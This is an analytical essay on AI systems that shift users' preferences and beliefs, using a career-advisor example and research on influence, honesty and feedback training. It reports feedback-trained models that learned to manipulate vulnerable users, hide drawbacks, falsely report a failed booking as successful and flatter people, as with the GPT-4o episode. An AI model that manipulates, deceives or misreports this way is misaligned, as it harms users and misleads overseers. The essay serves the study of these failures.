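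A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. Dana's case is ambiguous when the probability that the firm is sound lies between 0.5 and 0.857, because in that range her two types want different things.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Dana, treating the conversation as the first step and her decision as the second. Only the decision earns a reward. The advisor either stops after its report or goes on to talk about ambition.

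| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | What the advisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those she has at that step | talks about ambition |
| Final reward | those she has at the end | talks about ambition |
| Initial reward | those she had at the start | stops |
| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the advisor | depends on how she would have changed |
| Constrained real-time | those she has at that step, but the advisor may not alter how they develop | stops |
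| Myopic | those she has at that step, with no regard for later steps | is indifferent |
| Privileged | one set chosen by the designer | depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | all she could reach, each compared with inaction | stops |

An AI system that maximises real-time reward can gain by changing what a person wants, because each moment is scored by the values the person holds at that moment. In the paper's main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each step with them at −100 and each step without them at 10. Once converted, he values them at 100 and their absence at −100. Over three steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone earns 30, so the system converts him. The paper also proves a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a one-way, predictable change between them. If the average reward available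 after the change is higher than the best available without it, the real-time objective favours the change whenever the horizon is long enough.

A system that maximises real-time reward may influence a person even when both the original and the influenced self prefer inaction. Suppose the original self assigns 5 per step to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self assigns 25 and 20. The system influences the person because the influenced self's 20 for influence is more than the original self's 5 for inaction. This comparison assumes that numbers from different selves share a scale, as does the claim that Dana's gain of 6 outweighs a loss of 0.8.

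Dana's case also shows that the advisor's best action can depend on where the modeller divides the steps. If the conversation and the decision formed a single step, her home-minded self would judge both, and stopping would be the advisor's best action under either the real-time or the myopic objective.

Final reward counts only what the person wants at the end. In Bob's case, it favours conversion even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people rate a response after reading it, when it has already affected them. They compare real-time reward to recommender systems that maximise clicks. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, but they explain how a system could learn to influence people without anyone intending it.

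Judging by initial preferences protects the home-minded Dana, but it would equally preserve the preferences of a Bob who was already a conspiracy theorist, and would pull him back if he began to change his mind. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Yet the same objective can also lead a system to change a person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new preferences.

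The natural-shifts objective accounts for the changes a person would have gone through anyway. Suppose Dana, left alone, would have become career-minded with probability q. Under this objective, going is worth 6q − 0.8(1 − q), or 6.8q − 0.8, whatever she actually wants by then. This is positive when q exceeds about 0.118, so the advisor may talk her into ambition even though she would very probably have stayed home-minded. The objective also gives no credit for an improvement she would not have reached on her own.

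Requiring that her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the advisor rules out the talk about ambition. It also rules out almost any conversation that has a lasting effect on her, and in most of the paper's examples the advisor can comply only by doing nothing. Planning just one step ahead is no safeguard either, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, and a system that plans one step ahead ignores that later loss. A seemingly short-sighted system can also end up with the policy that long-range planning would have found, if developers train it to pick whatever raises a long-term measure, such as time spent per session, and keep retraining it on the results.

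A designer who gives priority to one set of preferences has to know which set is right. Even if the designer knows, serving those preferences may mean changing them, as with the reluctant poet.

### At least as good as doing nothing

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every reachable reward function rates it at least as highly as inaction:

V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π_inaction) for every θ in Θ

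Among the policies that pass, the advisor picks one for which no other passing policy is better for some θ without being worse for another. The criterion allows influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. An AI system may then push Taylor towards either career. The criterion doesn't determine which, although Taylor would become a different person depending on the push.

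The test works well for the home-minded Dana. Talking about ambition fails because her original self rates the result at −0.8, while the honest report passes. But suppose she arrives career-minded, and some other conversation could have made her home-minded. The honest report would lead her to go, which is worth 6 to her. Her home-minded self, which may never exist, would rate that at −0.8, so the report fails and the advisor must stay silent. It may report its evidence only if the probability that the firm is sound is at least 0.857, or so low that she would stay anyway. An advisor that could change people in more ways needs the approval of more possible selves, so it may say less.

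Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only policy that passes. They also note that a reward function in their model can't directly express a preference about which preferences to have, a limitation that affects all eight objectives. At a probability of 0.9, a home-minded Dana would take the job after an honest report. She would take the same job if the advisor also made her career-minded, and each reward function would give the two conversations the same score. If she minds being changed, the modeller has to attach a penalty to the advisor's words.

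The paper argues against finding a better formula that works in every case. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to get off the sofa and exercise. When she is tired she hates the nudges, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. If the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, the two problems are mathematically identical. Many people would approve of Diana's nudges and object to Bob's conspiracy theories, yet any rule that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike. A richer description could include differences between them, but someone would first have to decide which differences matter.

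### A fixed preference that changes anyway

Armstrong's forum post *Heroin model* shows why an advisor can't avoid the question by assuming that preferences never change. In the post, an AI system can force heroin on a person or leave the person alone. The system treats the person's preferences as a historical fact that it has to discover, much as an assistance game does. The possible preferences include conditional ones, such as strongly wanting heroin if it has been forced on you and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise.

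At first, the system assigns over 90% probability to the person disliking heroin. The expected value of forcing it is below −1.15 and that of refraining is above 1.15, so the system refrains. It then learns that people desperately seek more heroin after a forced dose but avoid it otherwise. The system also assumes that people are rational, so that what they do always reveals what they want. Only the conditional preference fits both behaviours. Under that preference, forcing heroin scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the system now forces it.

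The mistake is to count the craving as evidence of what the person wanted all along. In a better model, the drug overwrites the person's preferences and causes the craving whatever those preferences were, so the craving is not evidence about them. But, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the system can't learn which model is right by watching people, and in this example learning to predict them more accurately makes it treat them worse.

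Dana's advisor can make the same mistake. It observes that people like her go after a conversation about ambition and stay without one, and concludes that she has always had a conditional preference, to be career-minded if someone raises ambition and home-minded if not. It then compares 6 with 0 and raises ambition, which its model does not count as influencing her.

A reader's comment on *Heroin model* points out that subtracting 1,000 from the reward for everything that happens after a forced dose leaves the person's behaviour unchanged, because the person never chooses whether to receive the dose. The system therefore can't infer from behaviour that the forced branch is better, and the result depends on its prior. Armstrong replies that the strength of the craving was meant to indicate a high reward. The commenter asks why it couldn't equally indicate how bad it is to go without, and Armstrong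 concedes the point.

The objection applies to Dana too. Once she is career-minded, her choices show only that going is worth 6 more to her than staying. If staying now felt like failure and was worth −7 to her, going would be worth −1, and the talk about ambition would have made her worse off whether she went or stayed. The objection weakens the prediction that such a system will always manipulate people, but it also means that the system has no sound way to find out whether it should manipulate them.

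### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want and try to set limits on how. They treat preferences as layered: immediate wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and values. The state contains the world x, the layered preferences θ and the person's beliefs b. In the notation used here, it changes according to

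(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, m, d)

Here m is what the AI system does, which for an advisor is its message, and d is the interaction design, meaning how the product presents information, frames options and asks for input. The system's policy determines m, while designers and institutions control d. If a career-advice product opens every conversation by asking about the user's greatest ambition, it may make Dana career-minded even if every later message is balanced. Testing only the policy would miss this effect. The state has no separate variable for trust, so a modeller would need to add one to predict how much the same conversation changes what different people want.

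The system maximises its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole history τ, subject to five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. Four of them have formulas:

- Inner coherence: Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, xₜ, bₜ) ≤ ε_coh. D_coh measures how far the layers of preference disagree about what to do.
- Reflective endorsement: D_refl(τ; θ_N) ≤ ε_refl. D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is with the history, looking back with the preferences θ_N held at the end.
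- Bounded influence: Σₜ Δₜ ≤ B, and Δₜ ≤ δ_max at every step. Δₜ is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy π₀.
- Epistemic integrity: E[err(b′ⱼ)] ≤ err(bⱼ) for every belief bⱼ that affects preferences. The system may not be expected to increase factual error.

The fifth, empowerment, has no formula of its own. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should favour policies that keep the person's options open. According to the paper, researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly someone's actions determine what happens next.

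Most of these constraints permit the conversation about ambition. It contains no false statement, so it doesn't violate epistemic integrity. The career-minded Dana approves of it afterwards, so it satisfies reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as final reward. Inner coherence may even favour changing her completely over changing her in part. If the conversation changes her goals but not her identity, the logistic rule with β = 0.5 gives a 0.95 probability of going based on her goals and 0.40 based on her identity. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures the paper suggests for D_coh, is then about 0.28 bits. If the conversation changes every layer, the divergence is zero.

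That leaves bounded influence, whose effect depends on the numbers. Suppose Dana's preferences can lie anywhere between the two types, with c = 0 for home-minded and c = 1 for career-minded. At a belief of 0.8, going is worth 6.8c − 0.8 to her, so she changes her decision once c passes 0.118. Suppose also that she would stay at c = 0 under the baseline policy, and that the conversation's effect on her is predictable. Because Δₜ is her distance from the baseline, not the size of her latest move, a δ_max of 0.1 keeps c at or below 0.1 at every step, and she never changes her decision. As written, δ_max also caps how far she can end up from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. The cumulative limit, B, applies to the sum of her distances from the baseline over all steps, including those after the conversation has ended. A shift of 0.12 that lasts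 ten steps therefore uses more of B than a shift from 0 to 1 that lasts one step. A designer who relies on B alone to prevent the change of decision has to account for the length of the horizon when setting it.

The formula for Δₜ also compares averages. If a conversation is equally likely to push someone strongly towards a career or strongly away from it, the expected preferences may not change, and the constraint registers no influence. Shen and colleagues measured a small average change in beliefs that similarly hid large individual changes. Comparing whole distributions of preferences would avoid this problem.

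### Who sets the limits

Kanwal and Tran leave open the distance measures, the tolerances and the baseline, which they describe as partly normative choices. They suggest a baseline of minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, comparison with a human tutor. The baseline matters as much as any of the numbers. The talk about ambition is a large influence on Dana compared with silence, but it may be none compared with a human careers adviser who would also have asked about her ambitions. Kanwal and Tran add that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's present course reflects addiction or discrimination, because limiting influence would then protect the harm.

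They object that ParetoUD will often recommend inaction and that robustness alone makes alignment trivial. This is fair, but their own constraints avoid the problem only if the tolerances are above zero. With B = 0 and silence as the baseline, the advisor may not change her expected preferences at all, and their objective is almost the same as the constrained real-time objective.

Dana could set the limits herself by saying how much she is willing to be changed. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) considers the related proposal that people faced with a change in what they want should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. But these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones. While Dana is home-minded, she would rather stay that way, but once she is career-minded, she is glad to have changed, so her answer depends on when she is asked.

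Dana could commit herself in advance and have the advisor hold her to it. This is similar to what philosophers call resolute choice, which means making the plan that is best by your present preferences and following it even if those preferences change. Pettigrew objects that this would make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. The objection is weaker for one conversation with an advisor, since Dana could let the commitment expire after a month and then reconsider the job without the advisor.

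### The cost of holding people to their past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on Kanwal and Tran's work and study the opposite danger, an assistant that keeps people as they were. In their model, a person's values move towards those best suited to the environment at a rate ρ. They also move towards the assistant's picture of the person at a rate α, and the assistant updates that picture at a rate λ. If the best values drift steadily by v per step, the person ends up behind them by

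(α + λ)v / (λρ)

With the paper's default rates, α = λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the lag is 40v. If the assistant had no pull on the person (α = 0), the lag would be 20v. The distance between the person and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, or 10v, whatever the value of α. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it no longer matches them, so a stronger pull makes them worse off without giving them a reason to leave. In simulations of a sudden, large change in the environment, people with strongly anchoring assistants stayed badly adapted and kept using them.

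The model assumes that the assistant always pulls towards the past and that the environment always has one best set of values, and these assumptions determine the direction of the result. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and resisting a society's values may sometimes be right. For Dana, there is no best point between home and career for the model to track. But the model does show that a limit on influence should cover influence that prevents change as well as influence that causes it. An advisor that remembers Dana as home-minded and keeps framing her options that way for years may be influencing her as much as the one that talked about ambition.

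### Which changes are legitimate

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* states that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Applying this requirement depends on having a way to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

On one philosophical view, little has changed. Pettigrew describes someone who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but has wanted physical pleasure throughout. Perhaps Dana always wanted a life she could be proud of, and the conversation only changed her belief about which job would provide it. One can then ask whether the new belief is true. But the preference that stayed the same is often hard to name. Pettigrew's example is someone who doesn't want children now but would value parenthood above almost anything after adopting a child.

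Another answer is that the preferences of the person's true self are the ones that count. This is most convincing for temptation, as when someone means to spend five minutes on social media, wants thirty once logged on, and regrets it afterwards. Dana's case looks like this if her ambition fades in her first week at the firm, and then −0.8 seems the right figure. If her ambition lasts for decades, her case looks more like parenthood.

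Pettigrew's own view, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is that a person is a collective of selves with different values, and that the self who decides should use a weighted average of all their utilities. If Dana's later self has weight v, going is worth 6v − 0.8(1 − v), so going is justified if v is above 0.118. The average treats a later self that emerged from her own reflection the same as one that an advisor produced, unless the weights depend on how each self came about.

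Several recent papers focus on the process instead. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to bring an audience to a chosen conclusion, with Socratic inquiry, which it regards as the main model for changing people's views while leaving those views their own. An advisor following this model would question Dana about both home and career without steering her towards the job. The contrast is useful, but an advisor can also steer through its choice of questions, as Dana's did. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) looks for commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision, and denies that satisfying an induced preference is the same thing. Dana meets the first two conditions after the conversation, so the main test is whether she could still change her mind and whether the advisor would help her if she tried.

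It is often hard to observe how a person's preferences change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people who judged moral dilemmas over several sessions. Some of them became more consistent and relied on fewer features of each case. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to trust their later answers, or they may have stopped considering all the information, which would favour the earlier ones. The paper concludes that we need to understand what produced the change before deciding which answers an AI system should follow.

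*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, turns the distinction into working rules. Its criteria for distorted value judgements exclude cases where the AI helps users articulate values they already held, or where correcting a factual mistake naturally changes their view. They also exclude regret about an action that merely turned out badly. Under these rules, whether Dana's judgement was distorted depends largely on whether she already valued ambition. She might say that she did after either kind of conversation, so what she says afterwards is weak evidence. An advisor that asked what mattered to her before raising ambition would at least have an earlier answer for comparison.

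## What the advisor should maximise

Even if Dana's preferences stay fixed, so that only one reward function counts, the designer must decide what the advisor should maximise. Several reasonable objectives lead to different advice, and two cases are enough to distinguish most of them. In the first, Dana fully believes whatever figure the advisor gives her (w = 1). In the second, she moves only a fifth of the way towards it (w = 0.2). Averaged over her two types, an honest report of 0.8 is worth 3 in the first case and 0 in the second.

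### Her reward, judged by the advisor's beliefs

The natural starting point is the objective of an assistance game: Dana's own expected reward, calculated with the advisor's beliefs μ.

m* = argmaxₘ E_μ[R | m]

When the human fully trusts the advisor, an honest report averages 3, and no policy based on the same evidence can do better. When trust is low, the advisor overstates its evidence, as the section "How advice changes beliefs, trust and choices" showed.

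Dana may be right to be cautious, although that calculation treated her caution as an error. Suppose she thinks the advisor's evidence is good with probability 0.2 and otherwise worthless, and that the firm is sound with probability 0.4 if the evidence is worthless. After an honest report her belief should be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, which is what the averaging rule gives. At that belief, going is worth −0.4 to a career-minded Dana. The advisor that talks her into going expects an average of 3 across the two types, but if she is right about its evidence, the average is −0.2. If the evidence is good with probability r, going is worth 6r − 2(1 − r) = 8r − 2 to a career-minded Dana, which is negative when r is below 0.25.

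A defender of this objective can answer that a well-calibrated advisor has already allowed for its own mistakes, so events to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 happen 80% of the time. Overstating then helps Dana, at least in a single consultation. But an overconfident advisor will overstate in the same way, and so remove the caution that would have protected her.

### Her reward, judged by her own beliefs

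In the forum post *Policy Alignment*, Demski proposes using the person's beliefs instead. A helper should do what the person would want it to do, given her own probabilities as well as her own values. In the notation used here, an advisor with evidence e picks

m* = argmaxₘ E_b[R | the advisor sends m when its evidence is e]

where b is Dana's belief before the conversation.

One argument for this comes from the earlier finding that choices don't reveal probabilities and values separately. A career-minded Dana weighs a gain of 10 with probability 0.4 against a loss of 10 with probability 0.6, which gives products of 4 and −6. Someone who thinks the firm is sound with probability 0.5 and values the outcomes at 8 and −12 has the same products and makes the same choice. An advisor that works with Dana's own beliefs needs only these products, but one that substitutes its own probability of 0.8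 that the firm is sound has to know which description is right, because going is worth 6 under the first and 4 under the second.

Demski also considers a case where an AI system expects a plan to have good consequences, a person expects bad ones, and they have no time to test who is right. A system that maximises the person's reward according to its own beliefs carries out the plan, even if it has learned her values perfectly. A system that follows Demski's rule doesn't, because the person wouldn't want it to.

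If the advisor applies the rule to one message at a time, it is useless to Dana. At her belief of 0.4, going is worth −2 or −6.4, so any message that makes her go looks harmful. The advisor therefore sends no such message, and she stays at home.

The answer changes if she judges the advisor's whole policy before she knows what it will say. Suppose she expects its evidence to support a probability of 0.8 with probability 1/3 and 0.2 with probability 2/3, which averages to her 0.4. By her own beliefs, honest reporting is then worth 6/3 = 2 to a career-minded Dana, because she goes after a report of 0.8 and stays otherwise, while silence is worth 0. A policy of always reporting 0.8 gives her no information if she knows about it, and is worth −2 if she doesn't and believes every report. So, by her own beliefs, she would choose the honest policy, even though she would have rejected the individual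 message.

The same distinction comes up in the discussion under the post, where a commenter imagines an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers. The commenter argues that the AI should buy the ticket, even though the person, who doesn't know this, would object. Demski replies that it depends on whether she thinks the AI's beliefs about lottery tickets are well calibrated. If she does, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, so the AI buys one. Otherwise, she has no reason to want the ticket. The commenter suggests that this only shows how hard it is to optimise the right utility function. Demski answers that nobody can optimise a utility function without using some set of probabilities, and that a person has no reason to trust probabilities she can't check.

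When Dana's trust is low, an advisor with this objective respects her doubts. If she thinks the evidence is good only one time in five, an honest report never changes her decision, so honesty and silence are both worth 0 to her, and overstatement is worth less. If her doubts are misplaced, she misses the gain of 3 that a less scrupulous advisor would have obtained for her.

People's beliefs are often poor, which is an obvious objection to judging a policy by them. Demski replies that the AI can still use evidence when its policy is judged from the human's starting beliefs, as long as she expects evidence to help. For example, if she trusts a certain algorithm more than herself, the AI can run it and act on the output. This reply is weaker when her beliefs are incoherent, because the AI must then decide which of them to count as errors. She also can't judge a policy that is too complicated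 for her to understand.

### Limiting harm when her beliefs may be corrupted

The objective also has to use the beliefs Dana had before the advisor spoke. If it used her beliefs afterwards, the advisor would tell her that the firm is certainly sound, and a fully trusting, career-minded Dana would then value going at 10. After years of consultations, Dana may have no set of beliefs that the advisor hasn't influenced.

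Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, has proposed a safeguard for users who change their minds in ways that don't amount to learning. It treats the person at each point in the interaction as a separate player, with her own beliefs and reward function. It then compares the AI with a cautious baseline, which for an advisor could be silence. For some event S, let both the AI and the baseline run until S happens, and then let each switch to whatever policy is best by the user's beliefs. The AI's dangerousness is

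D(S) = E[reward | baseline until S] − E[reward | AI until S]

The designer requires D(S) to be small for every S. If the user's beliefs and preferences change over time, the formula becomes a sum of one-step losses, each evaluated using her beliefs and preferences at that step.

The event S matters because some harms show up only later. Suppose S is the moment tomorrow when a trustworthy careers adviser becomes available. If the AI says nothing today, the offer stays open, and a career-minded Dana expects the adviser's report to be worth 2. If the AI talks her into accepting today, she gets −2 by her present beliefs, so D(S) = 4. If it talks her into refusing today, she gets 0, so D(S) = 2, because she has lost the chance to use the adviser's report. Without S, we would see no harm in the refusal, because she would also have got 0 by deciding on her own to stay.

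Kosoy suggests that an AI could keep within such a bound by acting only where it has shown that it can predict the user's answers to randomly drawn questions, and following the baseline otherwise. But Kosoy also notes that while the AI may learn how Dana would answer a question, it can't establish that no counterargument would ever change her answer. And since an advisor that stays silent always meets the bound, the designer needs a separate requirement to make the advisor useful.

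### Her approval

A rating at the end of a conversation measures beliefs that the advisor has just influenced. Suppose the advisor tells a fully trusting Dana that the firm is sound with probability 0.95. Both types then take the job. A career-minded Dana thinks her prospects are worth 9 and a home-minded Dana thinks hers are worth 1.3, so the average rating is 5.15. On the advisor's evidence, their expected rewards are 6 and −0.8, an average of 2.6. Both averages would be 3 after an honest report, so the exaggeration raises the rating by 2.15 and lowers the reward by 0.4. Maximising uptake would also favour the exaggeration, because it raises the share who take the job from half to everyone.

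Approval can also reward the opposite error. If Dana opens by saying that the firm is surely about to fail and the advisor agrees, she stays at home and loses the whole 3.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the theory for people who rate an AI's work after seeing only part of what happened. Let G be the true total reward of a course of events, and G_obs the total that the person expects given what she has seen. An AI trained on her comparisons learns to maximise the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the true average J. For each course of events, define

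- the overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- the underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

The difference G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻, so J_obs − J equals the mean overestimation minus the mean underestimation. If one policy is best by J_obs but not by J, and another is best by J but not by J_obs, then the first has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger. The first policy must therefore make people overestimate more, underestimate less, or both, on average.

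Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises J_obs and people overestimate its reward more. This happens to Dana when the advisor says 0.95 instead of 0.8. She overestimates only when the firm turns out to be shaky, and her average overestimation roughly doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2. Overjustification is when an AI gives up real reward so that people underestimate its reward less, like a doctoral student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving that last week's work got done. The gap between J_obs and J disappears if the person knows the AI's policy and reasons perfectly. For example, if Dana knows that the advisor always says 0.95, she ignores it. In four small test cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three.

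Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the danger by repeatedly training an eight-billion-parameter language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. In another setting, it learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

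The model could also learn to harm only some users. When only 2% of users in a therapy-like setting responded well to harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from hints in their background and treated everyone else properly. Filtering the training data with another language model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often got no worse. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, and they wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often real users would reward it.

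The problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the model, and OpenAI launched it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

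A controlled experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, comes closer to Dana's case. They trained small language models as shopping advisors that could see product features hidden from the customer. Simulated customers gave the feedback, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the product met their needs. Two hundred people then used one of the resulting advisors:

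| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At the end of the chat, people could hardly tell the two advisors apart. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The first advisor's customers had negative utility on average, so they did worse than if they had bought nothing.

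Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what such training had changed. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the share of replies that said it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the advisor didn't know whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The model's internal estimates remained fairly sound, but its statements no longer followed them. The two papers share an approach and the same trained models, so they offer one good demonstration of the mechanism rather than two independent ones. The models also belong to an earlier generation.

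*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of the method, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(ηr), where r is the reply's score from the reward model and η is the strength of training. Suppose a model agrees with a mistake half the time and agreement scores one point higher than correction. With η = 1, the rate of agreement rises to e/(e + 1), or 73%. Publicly available reward models scored agreement higher than correction, on average, for roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

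Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops the increase. The developer subtracts λ from the score of every reply that agrees with a false belief, with

λ = max[0, (1/η) ln(M₁/M₀)]

where M₁ and M₀ are the average values of exp(ηr) for agreeing and correcting replies. In the example, λ is 1 and agreement returns to 50%. The correction only prevents training from making matters worse, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested it in training.

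Heavy optimisation can fail even by the standard of approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, tested on many real users. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. They measured engagement, so we can't tell from the results whether the conversations did people any good.

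Ratings given after the outcome are the best answer to these problems, and they return the advisor to the first objective. To avoid waiting for real outcomes, *RLHS* simulates them with the AI's own model of the world, which the advisor's claims to the customer can't affect. Telling Dana 0.95 then scores 2.6, and telling her 0.8 scores 3. But the score is still her reward judged by the AI's beliefs, so if Dana is wary, the advisor has the same reason to overstate as before.

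### A penalty on influence

If the trouble comes from changing Dana's beliefs, a designer might try to remove the advisor's reason for changing them. Causal influence diagrams help to locate that reason. They draw a decision problem as a network of arrows between the agent's decisions, its reward and everything else that matters. If a chain of arrows leads from a decision through some variable to the reward, the agent may have an incentive to control that variable. For an approval-trained advisor, the chain is

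message → Dana's belief → rating

and for one that maximises her reward, it is

message → Dana's belief → her choice → reward

Both chains pass through her belief, so the diagram shows an incentive to change what she thinks in both cases, but not whether the change would inform or mislead her.

A path-specific objective removes the incentive by calculating the reward as if the agent's actions had no effect on some delicate part of the state. In the standard toy example, a robot can reach an ice cream by a long path, for a reward of 1, or by a short path, for a reward of 10, but a person may be standing on the short path. Pushing the person aside would normally earn the robot 10. Under the path-specific objective, pushing earns 0, the reward the robot would get if the person were still in the way.

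If Dana's belief is the delicate part, the advisor's reward is calculated as if she still thinks 0.4 and stays at home, so every message scores 0. The advisor then has no reason to mislead or inform her, and even a tiny penalty for her reading time makes it stay silent. A designer could instead protect only her preferences and leave her beliefs about the firm open to influence. That would permit the honest report while removing any gain from the talk about ambition in the section "When advice changes what the person wants". But the designer would have to separate her preferences cleanly from her beliefs, and a belief such as "I would regret staying" may count as either. Even with no incentive to change her preferences, the advisor may still do so by accident.

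A numerical penalty allows some influence, but it has an odd side effect. Suppose the advisor maximises

E_μ[R] − κ|b′ − 0.4|

with Dana fully trusting. An honest report scores 3 − 0.4κ. A report just above 0.5 also sends only the career-minded type and scores nearly 3 − 0.1κ. For any positive κ, then, the advisor understates its evidence. Once κ exceeds about 30, it says nothing.

Developers can also weaken the incentive by taking ratings from people who have talked to one model and using them only to train a new model from scratch. The first model then gains nothing by changing its raters' standards, though the new model can still learn to produce whatever the raters overestimated.

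The penalty measures distance from what Dana already believed, which is the wrong reference point if she wants to learn. Measuring distance from the advisor's 0.8 instead would penalise inaccuracy, which leads to a rule about honesty.

### Honesty as a constraint

A designer can let the advisor maximise Dana's reward, as judged by its own beliefs, but only with messages that report those beliefs accurately. Any figure it gives must then be 0.8. A fully trusting Dana gets 3, and the advisor can't report 0.6 or 0.85 instead, even though either would earn her the same reward. A wary Dana gets 0, because the constraint forbids the overstatement that would have persuaded her.

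Following the rule means accepting that loss, but the advisor can reduce it honestly by setting out its evidence or, over many consultations, by earning the trust of people who check its advice.

The constraint must be tight and apply to the messages themselves. At w = 0.2, any figure above 0.9 persuades a career-minded Dana, so a tolerance of more than 0.1 would again allow the overstatement. Kanwal and Tran's rule about epistemic integrity, which forbids an AI system to increase factual error, is too weak for this purpose. If error means the distance between Dana's belief and the advisor's 0.8, the rule permits false messages that reduce that distance. Telling a wary Dana that the firm is certainly sound reduces her error from 0.4 to 0.28, and telling a trusting Dana 0.95 reduces it from 0.4 to 0.15.

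An advisor can also mislead with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks. *Machine Bullshit* calls this paltering and finds that training on immediate satisfaction made it more frequent and more harmful. Dana's advisor could do the same by showing her only the favourable documents. An honesty rule therefore has to cover what the advisor selects as well as what it asserts, and selection is hard to check. People who labelled such rhetoric in the study's validation experiments barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), though a language model used as a judge matched the majority 70–90% of the time.

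Explicit claims are easier to audit. The same paper proposes an index equal to

1 − |corr(p, y)|

where p is the probability that the model privately assigns to a statement and y is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. An index near 1 means that its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, so an auditor has to check the sign of the correlation too. The index wouldn't catch an advisor that palters, since each of its claims may match what it believes.

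### Facts and plans from the advisor, values from the person

A broader version of the honesty rule specifies the advisor's purpose. The forum post *On The Formal Definition of Alignment* proposes that an AI system should give a person accurate models of the world and the best plans for their current values, and leave any change in those values to that person. The two can still discuss values, but both should be about equally likely to change their minds. For Dana, the advisor would report 0.8 and add that going makes sense if she puts her career first, and staying if she puts home first. The result is 3 with full trust and 0 with low trust. Dana can also see how the advice depends on what she wants.

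A reader objects that this amounts to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The post's author replies that the AI would never predict or drive a change in values and wouldn't assume that people's values converge. But the author allows manipulation in rare cases, such as when someone's values are extremely dangerous. Another comment is that somebody then has to look ahead and decide whose freedom to limit, which was much of the older proposal.

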